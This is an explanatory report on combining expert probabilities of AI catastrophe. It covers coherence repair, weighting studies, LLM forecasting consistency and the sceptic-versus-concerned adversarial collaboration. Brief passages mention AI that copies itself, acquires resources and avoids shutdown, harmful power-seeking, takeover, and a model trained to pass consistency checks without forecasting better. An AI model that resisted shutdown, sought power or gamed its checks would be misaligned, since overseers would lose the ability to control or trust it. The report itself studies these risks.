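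De Bona and Staffel (2021), in *Updating Incoherent Credences*, recommend updating from one of the coherent sets of probabilities closest to the person's original answers. They measure incoherence by the largest sure loss a bettor could inflict with stakes of up to $1, and look for updating plans that don't increase it. For the expert above, every such plan puts the probability of catastrophe between 15% and 25% once human-level AI arrives. Adopting the expert's own conditional estimate may increase the sure loss. In one of their examples, a person's conditional estimate of 30% conflicts with their other answers. Adopting it when the condition comes true raises the sure loss from 23 to 36 cents, while moving to 44% does not increase it.

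So it is usually better to repair first, while the analyst can still use the answers about outcomes the news will rule out. In the AI example the order makes little difference. Repairing by squared distance gives 19.4% if done before the news and 20% if done after, while proportional rescaling gives 16.7% either way. De Bona and Staffel add that someone who discovers the source of the error should correct it instead. If the expert had mistyped 10% as 6%, the right answer after the news would be 25%.

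Analysts who give coherent experts more weight have a particular reason to calculate the weights before any news arrives. Otherwise, two experts who reason in the same way and each make an arithmetic mistake could get different weights just because one of the mistakes was about a scenario that happened to come true.

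## Whether enforced consistency makes estimates more accurate

The accuracy theorem guarantees that repairing an expert's incoherent answers improves their total accuracy score, but the gain may be tiny, and the answer that matters most may become less accurate. Giving coherent experts more weight has no such guarantee. Researchers have tried both methods on questions with known answers, sometimes with large gains. Whether estimates of AI catastrophe would improve as much depends on what caused those gains.

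### Fifty intelligence analysts

In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (2018), Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami gave 50 British analysts a puzzle about a person who belonged to one of four fictional tribes. The analysts knew the size of each tribe, how common 12 traits were in each, and which traits the person had. If the traits are independent within each tribe, Bayes' theorem gives probabilities of 8%, 15%, 46% and 31% for the four tribes. Half the analysts used Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a standard intelligence method that scores how badly each piece of evidence fits each hypothesis. The others worked however they liked.

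The four probabilities should have added up to 100%. On average they added up to 177% among analysts who used the method and 154% among the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. The same analysts also estimated the probabilities that the person came from a friendly or a hostile tribe, and those two added up to 95% and 98% on average, respectively. As support theory predicts, people whose probabilities for two complementary options add up to about 100% can still give probabilities that add up to far more for a longer list.

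Mandel and colleagues measured error as the average distance from the correct probabilities. They also tested random numbers for comparison.

| Answers | Analysts' error | Random numbers' error |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 23 points | 33 points |
| Repaired by squared distance | 15 points | 21 points |
| Repaired, then averaged across people | 9 points | About 14 points |

The last figure for random numbers is calculated. The average of many random answers approaches 25% for each tribe, which is off by 13.5 points.

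The analysts' error fell by 14 points, or 61%. Repair accounted for eight of those points and averaging for the other six. Averaging alone could not have brought the error below 16 points, because the analysts' totals were about 65 points too high and averaging doesn't remove an error that people share.

But repair cut the error of random numbers by 36%, almost exactly as much as the analysts' 35%. The improvement therefore came from the fact that exactly one tribe was correct, not from anything the analysts knew about the tribes. Even after repair, the analysts were on average slightly less accurate than someone who ignored the evidence and gave each of the four tribes 25%. Averaging did bring out some knowledge, since larger groups of analysts ranked the tribes more accurately and larger groups of random answers did not. Averaging just three people produced most of the reduction in error.

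Coherence weighting did slightly worse than equal weighting here. Proportional rescaling would have left an error of 13 points instead of 15. However, one puzzle with one set of correct answers can't show which repair is better in general.

Repair also helps more when the original answers are more incoherent. It improved accuracy by about 1.4 standard deviations in the group whose totals averaged 177%, and by 0.7 in the other group. Someone whose four probabilities add up to 165% can expect repair to improve their total Brier score by about 0.11. For the survey respondent who gave 8%, 9% and 90%, the improvement is 0.0016, about 65 times smaller. Respondents who had to divide exactly 100% among the outcomes gain nothing.

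### Coherence as a clue to knowledge

Karvetski and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, combined repair with coherence weighting and improved accuracy by up to 30% over a plain average. In their study, 58 psychology students judged four statements on each of 60 general-knowledge topics. For example, one topic's statements were that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that he was not, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that it was one of the two. Twenty-eight students saw each topic's statements together, while the other 30 saw one statement from every topic before returning to the first topic.

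*The Wisdom of the Coherent* (Collins, Mandel and colleagues, 2023) reanalysed these two experiments along with four others, in which 2,858 people calculated probabilities about two species of turtle from statistics they were given. It repaired everyone's answers before weighting them, so any further gain came from the weighting alone.

| | General knowledge | Turtles |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 58 | 2,858 |
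| Largest reduction in error compared with equal weights | 21.4% | 38.0% |
| Why coherent people were more accurate | Knowing the fact makes all the answers fit together | The calculation that gives the right answer also gives a coherent one |

The reductions are the best results from many combinations of group size, formula and weighting strength. An analyst who has to choose these settings in advance should expect smaller reductions.

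Collins and colleagues call the mechanism in the turtle experiments causal and the one in the general-knowledge experiments diagnostic. A student who knows that Armstrong was first will answer 100%, 0%, 0% and 100% without thinking about the rules of probability, but one who is guessing has to remember earlier guesses to stay coherent, which is hard with 59 other topics in between. Accordingly, coherence weighting worked better when statements on the same topic were far apart.

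Survey designers therefore have to choose between showing related questions side by side, which helps experts correct their own contradictions, and separating them, which makes contradictions a better sign of who is guessing.

Some people's answers are coherent by accident. A student who answers 50% to every statement passes the complement check, because the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 100%. The same student fails on "Armstrong or Aldrin", which should get 100%, the sum of the two separate probabilities, but gets 50%. Karvetski and colleagues got better results when they left the complement rule out of the calculation of the weights. In the turtle experiments, four people answered 50% to everything and passed every check. Larger groups were more likely to include one of them, and with the strongest weighting, accuracy fell as groups grew.

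It also matters whether coherence on one subject predicts accuracy on another. When Collins and colleagues weighted students by their coherence on the other 59 topics, accuracy improved slightly if the statements were far apart and hardly at all if they were together. The gain was larger for the turtles, where the same calculation recurred. *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* reports an experiment on both forecasts and events with known probabilities. Repairing the estimates to make them coherent always improved accuracy, but the benefit of weighting varied with the method and was smaller on questions unrelated to those used to set the weights.

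*Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters* (Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein, 2025) introduces a questionnaire that tests coherence separately from any forecast. An AI panel's organisers could give it to every member beforehand. A good score would show skill with probabilities, but the results above suggest it would be a much weaker sign of understanding AI.

### What would have to hold for AI catastrophe

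| Condition for a similar gain | In the experiments | For AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| The answers contain large contradictions | The analysts' totals averaged about 165% | Often small, and zero where respondents must divide 100% |
| A known rule turns agreed inputs into the right answer | The researchers supplied the statistics, and Bayes' theorem did the rest | Experts dispute the inputs |
| Somebody on the panel knows the answer | Some students knew who was first on the moon | Nobody can know yet |
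| Coherence is hard to achieve without knowledge | True when related statements were far apart | Answering 0% to every catastrophe is enough |
| Analysts can tune the weights on similar questions | The questions had known answers | Only short-run questions have known outcomes |

The second condition can hold for part of a forecast. The expert who gave 60% to human-level AI, 10% to extinction if it arrives and 3% to both together may have made a multiplication error. If so, changing the 3% to 6% represents the expert's view more faithfully, but it makes the forecast more accurate only if the 60% and the 10% are good estimates. The experiments don't show whether such estimates are good, because the researchers supplied the inputs.

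The third condition is the hardest to replace. The diagnostic mechanism works because knowing a fact makes a person both accurate and coherent. An AI expert may know far more than a colleague about how models behave and still have no settled probability of extinction. Such an expert might contradict themselves because they are weighing several serious arguments, while someone with one simple argument can more easily stay coherent.

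### The tournament's resolved questions

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is the best available test of the fifth condition, because the same people answered short-run questions and questions about catastrophe. Four of its 38 resolved questions concerned AI progress. Three were about scores on standard tests, namely MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was about AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probabilities that each group gave to what happened:

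| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The superforecasters' average logarithmic score on these figures is −2.6, compared with −1.6 for the experts. No consistency check would have caught the error, because it is coherent to give 2.3% to a gold medal by that date and 97.7% to no gold medal, and also coherent to expect slow progress on all four questions.

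Weighting by coherence might have made the combined forecast worse by favouring the superforecasters. *How generalizable is good judgment?* reports that superforecasters matched or beat less accurate forecasters and undergraduates on tests of coherence.

That doesn't mean the domain experts deserve more weight in general. The four outcomes all reflect the same rapid progress in language models, so they are much weaker evidence than four unrelated successes would be. On the short-run questions as a whole, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50.

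Taking the median of participants' forecasts, without repairing any inconsistencies, improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over the individual forecasts, which is a large gain. But there was only weak evidence that the medians were more accurate than a formula that assumed nothing would change, and no evidence that they were more accurate than one that extended current trends. Neither formula helps much with extinction. The no-change formula gives extinction a probability of zero, which would appear correct every year until extinction happened.

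Participants' short-run accuracy was almost unrelated to their beliefs about long-run risk, so weighting them by their accuracy on the resolved questions would probably change the combined estimate of AI extinction risk very little. If weighting them by coherence changes the estimate a lot, better short-run forecasting is unlikely to explain the change, and analysts need another reason to prefer the new estimate.

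### Correcting language models' forecasts

Language models will answer thousands of related questions, so researchers can test methods for repairing inconsistent estimates on a larger scale than any expert panel allows. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested a range of models on ten consistency rules and compared each model's violations with its Brier score on questions that had since resolved.

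Violations of the product rule were the best predictor of accuracy. Forecasters that violated it more had worse Brier scores, with a correlation of 0.92 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions written from news articles. For the complement rule, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. Part of the relationship exists because stronger models are both more consistent and more accurate. But the models' error rates on college-level MMLU questions had correlations of only 0.55 and 0.38 with their Brier scores, so violations of the product rule seem to measure something closer to forecasting skill.

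Paleka and colleagues then tried to improve a model's forecasts by correcting its contradictions. Their program generated related questions and replaced the model's answers with the consistent set of probabilities that would earn the largest guaranteed profit in bets against the original answers. The new forecasts broke the targeted rules less often, but they did not reliably follow other rules better or predict outcomes more accurately.

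*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) reports a more detailed comparison, using GPT-5.1 with web search on 1,587 questions from the benchmark ForecastBench. For each question, another model wrote related ones, such as its opposite and broader or narrower versions. Negative numbers in this table are improvements.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in subset-rule violations |
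|---|---|---|
| Nearest consistent set, by squared distance | −2.8% | −100% |
| Asking GPT-5.1 to make its forecasts consistent | +4.0% | −100% |
| Averaging ten separate answers to each question | −6.6% | −53% |
| A trained model that reads the reasoning behind each forecast | −9.3% | −83% |
| The same, without the reasoning | −2.7% | −79% |
| The same, with the reasoning but no training for consistency | −9.7% | −37% |

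The two methods that removed every contradiction were far from the most accurate. One made the forecasts worse, and the other, which replaced them with the nearest consistent set, improved the scores by 2.8%. The accuracy theorem did not guarantee this gain, because it applies to each group of related answers as a whole, while the scores count only the original questions.

The last two rows show that most of the larger gain in accuracy disappeared without the reasoning. Removing the training for consistency left accuracy about the same but led to many more contradictions.

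Yuan and colleagues use an example to explain why reasoning helps. A forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one percentage point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. The nearest consistent set puts both at 45%. If the true probabilities are 40% and 30%, this adjustment makes the first forecast wrong when it had been right. Examining the reasons behind the two forecasts might have shown which one to trust.

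This is a good argument for collecting written rationales in an AI risk survey. It is a weaker argument for training a model to reconcile them, because Yuan and colleagues trained their model on questions with known outcomes, and nobody has such questions about AI catastrophe.

A contradiction can still help locate errors. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) gave seven recent models problems with exact answers, asking for a direct estimate of each probability and for the parts needed to calculate it. The average gap between the direct and calculated estimates ranged from 0.08 in log-odds for GPT-6.1 Sol to 0.37 for Claude Haiku 5.5. Within every model, larger gaps were associated with larger errors in the direct estimate, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Some of this association is unavoidable, because two answers that are far apart cannot both be close to the truth.

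Which answer was more accurate depended on the model. When Gemini 3.8 Flash's two answers were far apart, the decomposed estimate was more accurate 64% of the time. For Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the direct estimates had smaller errors on average. If an expert gives 5% directly and 12% in steps, an analyst therefore has a reason to ask more questions, but no general reason to prefer either number.

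Potash also asked some questions in three wordings. Gemini 3.8 Flash and another model, GLM 5.3, had the same average gap, but GLM's gaps mostly varied with the wording, so averaging over several wordings would shrink them. More of Gemini's gaps persisted across wordings, and averaging would not remove those. One round of questions is also not enough to distinguish the two kinds of inconsistency in a human expert.

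Coherence scores can also depend on how a question is presented. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measured the largest profit a bettor could guarantee against models' forecasts about stock returns. Adding irrelevant details could make the models about ten times more incoherent. If people react at all similarly, analysts should compare coherence scores only between experts who saw the same text.

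Research reviewed in *Revealed Rationality* (2026) shows that developers can train models to be more coherent. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained this way could learn to pass consistency checks without forecasting any better. The checks would then be a poorer guide to its accuracy.

### 241 models that agree

Different models can also agree without adding evidence. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers one of the extinction questions from the 2023 researcher survey, and averaged five answers from each model.

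| | 241 models | 1,321 AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation | 4.6 points | 23 points |

If the models' answers were independent and unbiased, the standard error of their mean would be only 0.3 percentage points, and the risk would almost certainly be close to 10%. Kauk doubts that the answers are independent. The models probably learned from much of the same text, including published surveys of experts, and developers train them in similar ways. The models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations. If the models all took the figure from the same sources, they would agree just as closely whether or not it was right.

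The models' agreement also increased over time, without any clear change in their estimates. The standard deviation was 5.5 points among models released before 5 March 2026 and 3.4 among later ones. This could reflect accumulating evidence, as it might on a panel of human experts, but it could equally mean that newer models share more of their training data.

Some of the variation is harder to explain as copying. More expensive models gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. But price is only a rough guide to ability, and more capable models may have memorized the literature on AI risk better. Kauk suggests testing whether the estimates persist when developers leave published figures out of the training data. Until someone does that, treating the 241 models as 241 extra experts would count the existing literature twice.

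### How much a repair can matter

Checking for consistency can remove errors that show up when probabilities violate a known relation between events. It can also give some indication of which experts answered carefully or knew the subject. It adds no evidence about AI itself, and it cannot reveal a mistake that all the experts share if each expert's probabilities are consistent.

For AI catastrophe, the errors that repair can remove may also be smaller than those it leaves. Repairing the answers of 8%, 9% and 90% improved the Brier score by only 0.0016. Repair does not change Ann's 2% or Ben's 20% for extinction, yet their scores on that question will differ by 0.04 if there is no extinction and by 0.32 if there is. An analyst with one more hour would do better to ask Ann and Ben why they disagree than to search for the last few points of incoherence in either one's answers.

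## When consistent experts still disagree: what one number hides and how to report it

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents describe each other's position fairly and agree beforehand on what evidence would change their minds. The institute asked 22 people with opposite views of AI risk to work out why they disagreed. Eleven were "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, who had all put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The other eleven were "concerned" researchers whom the organisers expected to put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 10%.

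Checking for coherence can't settle a dispute like this, because both sides can be coherent, and coherentization then leaves their estimates unchanged. A theorem by Robert Aumann may not settle it either. As *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains, rational people who start from the same prior must end up with the same probability if their current probabilities and their rationality are common knowledge. But experts on AI risk may not start from the same prior, and the rules of probability don't require them to.

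### Eight weeks of argument

The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project and the concerned group 31. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, report how little the estimates moved:

| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |
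| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

An existential catastrophe here meant human extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", in which either world output stays below $1 trillion a year or the population stays below a million for at least a million years. This excludes a future in which billions of people live on without any power over AI, which Carlsmith's definition could include. One concerned participant lowered their estimate partly because of this exclusion, moving some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover.

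News events explain much of even the small convergence. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three cited the response of governments and the public to AI risk, which had grown after the release of GPT-4. Adversarial collaborators in other fields don't often report a clear change of mind either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars surveyed reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

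Rosenberg and colleagues found that each group could summarise the other's arguments well, which is evidence against simple misunderstanding. However, a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary noticed that the concerned group began its own account with the claim that survival requires many things to go right, and the sceptics left this out when they summarised that group's position. The claim, which Soares also pressed against Carlsmith, makes survival rather than catastrophe the outcome that needs a long chain of steps.

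### Looking for questions that would narrow the gap

The participants also searched for "cruxes", questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their estimates for 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents on this question from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, or by about 5%.

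Some of the difficulty is arithmetical. By the rule of total probability, the average of a person's possible future estimates, weighted by how likely they think each is, must equal their present estimate. Suppose both sides give an event a 50% chance. The concerned person would go from 20% to 25% if it happened and 15% if it didn't, and the sceptic would go from 0.12% to 0.2% or 0.04%. The gap would become 24.8 or 14.96 points, which average 19.88, the same as the current gap. As long as the concerned person's estimate would stay higher than the sceptic's, a question can narrow their expected gap only if they disagree about how likely its answers are.

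Answers to some questions could still change people's minds, even though the result for convergence was weak. For at least half of each group, some question was at least 5–10% as informative as learning whether the catastrophe happens. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a concerned participant who puts the probability of catastrophe at 25% and gives some event a 20% chance. If the event happens, their estimate of catastrophe falls to 6.2%, and otherwise it rises to 29.7%.

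The most informative questions were mostly different for the two groups. The concerned group would learn most from progress in alignment research, while the sceptics would learn most from new lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power harmfully. Neither group would learn much from near-term economic effects, which take up much of the public argument. Both would learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds. That may be sensible, since trusted colleagues usually have reasons for doing so, but it also means errors can spread through a group.

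### Where the two groups part

The groups barely disagree about whether powerful AI is coming. The sceptics gave a median probability of 90%, and the concerned group 88%, that AI will outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. If an AI catastrophe requires such AI, dividing each group's median probability of catastrophe by its median for the AI's arrival gives the risk once it arrives, which is about 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned group. Using the sceptics' arrival forecast would raise the concerned group's overall risk only from 20% to 20.5%. Nearly all the disagreement is therefore about what happens after such AI arrives, though the calculation ignores how late in the century each group expects it.

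Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found a similar pattern among economists and AI specialists. They disagreed about long-run growth and employment mainly because they had different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less because they disagreed about how fast AI would improve. Those are economic forecasts, so they don't explain the dispute about extinction, but they are another reason to doubt that agreeing on a timeline would end it.

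The 22 participants disagreed more about the timing of what happens after AI becomes capable than about when it becomes capable. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The groups also differed on how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult for an advanced AI, and how well society would respond to the danger.

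The difficulty of killing the last survivors explains only part of the gap. When the question was whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years, the two groups' medians were 1% and 32%, and the ratio between them fell from 167 to 32.

Newer forecasts also show disagreement about how society would respond. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that some participants in the June 2026 wave of the expert panel expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. Superforecasters on that panel doubt that AI will cause extinction, but not because they think AI is generally harmless. They gave a 70% chance to an AI-driven event killing at least 50 people or causing $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with the experts' 62%.

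The two groups' estimates are much closer over a longer period and a wider set of harms. The sceptics gave a median of 30%, and the concerned group 40%, to AI causing extinction, halving the population or making human life very unhappy within the next thousand years. The sceptics' 30% is consistent with their 0.12%. Even if the yearly risk were constant, a 30% risk over a thousand years would imply only about 2.7% before 2100, and the sceptics expected AI to gain control centuries later. But because the period and the set of harms changed together, the 30% and 40% figures don't show which change narrowed the gap more.

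Rosenberg and colleagues also report that the concerned group put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. Readers of the institute's summary disputed whether this is a difference in worldview. One noted that nobody had checked whether the concerned participants reason this way about other subjects. Another suggested that anyone predicting a break with history needs a theory of why it will happen, while a sceptic can point to the historical record. A third replied that long arguments about the future usually fail, and that people making one should worry when it doesn't persuade a group of proven forecasters.

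I think the second reader is right about where the long arguments come from, and the third is right that this doesn't make them reliable. But history doesn't clearly support the sceptics. The sceptics started by observing that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group by observing that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones, as humans did with large mammals on most continents. Both groups rely on precedents, and they disagree about which one AI resembles.

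### Does knowing the safety literature explain it?

Experts may also disagree because many of them have never encountered the arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students and found two clusters of opinion. Some saw AI as a tool that people can control and switch off, while others saw it as an agent that may develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation.

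Most respondents knew little about some central ideas in AI safety. Instrumental convergence is the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on, and 63% of respondents had never heard of it or had heard only the name. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off" a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

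Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the arguments than from rejecting them. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites Field's survey as showing that experts disagree partly because their exposure to safety ideas differs. The data support a weaker claim, since familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at only −0.23 with the view that catastrophic risks are overstated, which corresponds to about 5% of the variation in that view. People who are already worried may also read more about safety.

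A small group in the sample could also account for much of the correlation. About 9% of respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship programme that Field also took part in. They knew the terms best and averaged 1.57 on a five-point scale of agreement that the risks are overstated, compared with 3.27 for academics. Calculating the correlation among academics alone would help to check this.

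Field also gave each participant one of four short readings, three about the dangers of advanced technology and one ordinary news article about AI. Opinions hardly moved, and Field found no significant effect. A few minutes of reading is a weak test, but the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration had far more exposure and their median rose by only 0.02 percentage points. Ignorance of the literature may well matter among machine-learning researchers who have never looked into the subject, but it can't explain much of the gap between those 22 people.

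### How much of the spread is disagreement?

An analyst can also measure disagreement directly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* divides the spread of its experts' forecasts into two parts:

total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of the experts' means

The average variance of the experts' individual forecasts measures how unsure each expert is, and the variance of their mean forecasts measures how much they disagree. Across the questions where experts could express uncertainty, individual uncertainty made up 49% of the total variance and disagreement 51%. Disagreement made up 47% for the share of American work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030, and 59% for the share of new drug sales in 2027 from drugs discovered with AI.

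We can't assume the 51% holds for extinction, because those questions were about progress and adoption. The method can also understate disagreement about rare events. A yes-or-no event with probability p has a variance of p(1 − p). If two people give 0.12% and 20%, the average of their own variances is 0.081 and the variance between them is 0.010. Disagreement is only 11% of the total variance, even though one estimate is 167 times the other. For small risks, the separate estimates are much clearer than a variance share.

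### What pooling does to the gap

Combining the two final medians gives a figure that describes neither group. The figure also depends heavily on the pooling method and each group's weight.

| Weight on the concerned group | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6.1% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| 70% | 14.0% | 4.8% |

There is no special reason to weight the experts equally here. The groups are the same size because the organisers recruited eleven people for each, and they chose people who disagreed. An equally weighted pool of all 22 estimates would therefore partly reflect how the organisers recruited. The median has the same weakness. It must lie between the sceptical group's highest estimate (2%) and the concerned group's lowest (2.4%), so it depends on the two people nearest the middle.

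Two group medians can also hide disagreement within each group. The sceptics' highest estimate was 20,000 times their lowest, a much larger ratio than the one between the two medians.

### The case for one number

Some decisions need a single probability. Suppose a programme would remove a tenth of the risk, however large that risk is, and a funder thinks each group is equally likely to be right. The programme's expected benefit is then proportional to the arithmetic mean, 10.1%. Using 1.7% would understate the benefit by a factor of six.

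Averaging the two estimates also scores better on average than choosing one by coin toss. If no catastrophe happens, the two medians have Brier penalties of almost 0 and 0.04, which average 0.020, while their mean has a penalty of 0.010. If a catastrophe happens, the medians' average penalty is 0.819 and the mean's is 0.809. The difference is 0.0099 in both cases, which is the variance between the two estimates. Someone who could tell which group was right would do better by following it, but the tournament's short-run results give no good way to tell.

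Before pooling the estimates, the funder should work out what probability would change the decision. If the programme is worthwhile at any risk above 0.1%, both medians justify it and the choice of pool doesn't matter. Several sceptics reasoned this way, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". If the threshold is 5%, the two groups' medians lead to opposite decisions, and so do the two equally weighted pools.

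### The case against

A pooled probability is a poor guide to what evidence should change it, because the groups behind it may respond to different evidence. For example, success in alignment research might halve only the concerned group's estimate, while a demonstration of harmful power-seeking might triple only the sceptics' estimate.

| | Sceptics | Concerned | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
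|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any news | 0.12% | 20% | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| Alignment research succeeds | 0.12% | 10% | 5.1% | 1.1% |
| AI seeks power harmfully | 0.36% | 20% | 10.2% | 2.9% |

The power-seeking demonstration tripled one group's estimate but barely changed the arithmetic mean, so anyone looking only at that mean would conclude that the demonstration hardly mattered. The geometric mean of odds responds to both groups, but it doesn't show which group changed its estimate or why.

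A single number also hides minority views that may turn out to be right. In 2025 the expert panel's median forecast was a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027. But a quarter of the experts gave 3% or less, and a tenth gave about 45% or more.

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, has a more basic objection, which is that one probability mixes up evidence and ignorance. Lohn would divide an expert's view into certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance, with the three adding up to 100%. The probability is the certainty for catastrophe divided by the total certainty in either direction. Using the medians from the start of the collaboration, Lohn shows that the groups could have agreed completely about the evidence for catastrophe:

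| | Certain it will happen | Certain it won't | Ignorance | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.1% |
| Concerned | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 25% |

These divisions are only possibilities, since nobody asked the participants for them. To learn the actual divisions, Lohn recommends also asking every expert how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and, separately, how strong the evidence is that it won't.

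They are good questions, but combining the answers is risky. In one of Lohn's examples, two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the rest of each expert's probability represents ignorance, their combined certainty is 32%. If it represents certainty that catastrophe won't happen, one standard rule gives 4.2%, the same as treating the two answers as independent evidence and starting from a prior of 50%. Lohn acknowledges that different rules can produce strange and varied results. It seems better to report both answers beside the probability without combining them.

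Decision-makers can also avoid pooling by comparing their options under each expert's estimate. *The Economics of p(doom)* examines how much a planner should pay to eliminate the risk, using several scenarios matched to well-known experts' estimates instead of predicting one probability. If the best choice is the same in every scenario, the planner can act without settling the dispute.

### A reporting standard

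The best compromise is to publish a single number only alongside the information needed to see what went into it. Before giving any probabilities, the four imaginary experts in the example below said whether they expected future AI systems to be tools without goals of their own. P and Q said yes, and R and S said no.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Exact wording | "What is the probability that AI causes human extinction by the end of 2100?" The next question added "because humans lose control of it". |
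| Raw answers, any route | P 0.1%, Q 0.3%, R 15%, S 25% |
| Raw answers, loss of control | P 0.05%, Q 0.2%, R 20%, S 20% |
| Contradictions found | R gives loss of control a higher probability than extinction by any route. R did not reply to a follow-up question. |
| Size of each adjustment | Squared distance changes both of R's answers to 17.5%, and binary divergence changes both to 17.4%. Nobody else's answers change. |
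| Result, squared distance and arithmetic mean | 10.7% (10.1% without the repair) |
| Result, binary divergence and geometric mean of odds | 2.1% (2.0% without the repair) |
| Separate groups, arithmetic mean | 0.2% for P and Q, 21.3% for R and S |
| Separate groups, geometric mean of odds | 0.17% for P and Q, 20.9% for R and S |
| Where the groups part | Both think human-level AI by 2100 is likely (90% and 85%). If it arrives, P and Q put extinction at about 0.2%, and R and S at 25%. |
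| What would change their minds | A demonstration of harmful power-seeking for P and Q, and success in alignment research for R and S |

The repair changes the panel's estimate by at most 0.6 percentage points, while the choice of pooling method changes it fivefold. Within each group, the two methods give nearly the same estimate. When methods give similar estimates within groups but different ones for the whole panel, the report should give each group's estimate first, then any pooled figure for the panel.

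The analyst should also define the groups before seeing the probabilities. Splitting a panel into high and low answers always produces two groups that disagree, even if opinion is spread evenly between them. Grouping experts by their answers to a prior question about how AI works, like the one in the example, can show whether their estimates differ with their outlook.

Publishing the raw answers lets readers try other ways of grouping and pooling them. For the 2023 project, the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* repository lists each participant's forecasts on the cruxes under an alias and includes the code behind the report's tables. A small panel of well-known experts may need more protection than aliases, because colleagues could recognise them from their answers. In that case the analyst can publish the ranges and group estimates and let other researchers see the individual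 answers under a confidentiality agreement.
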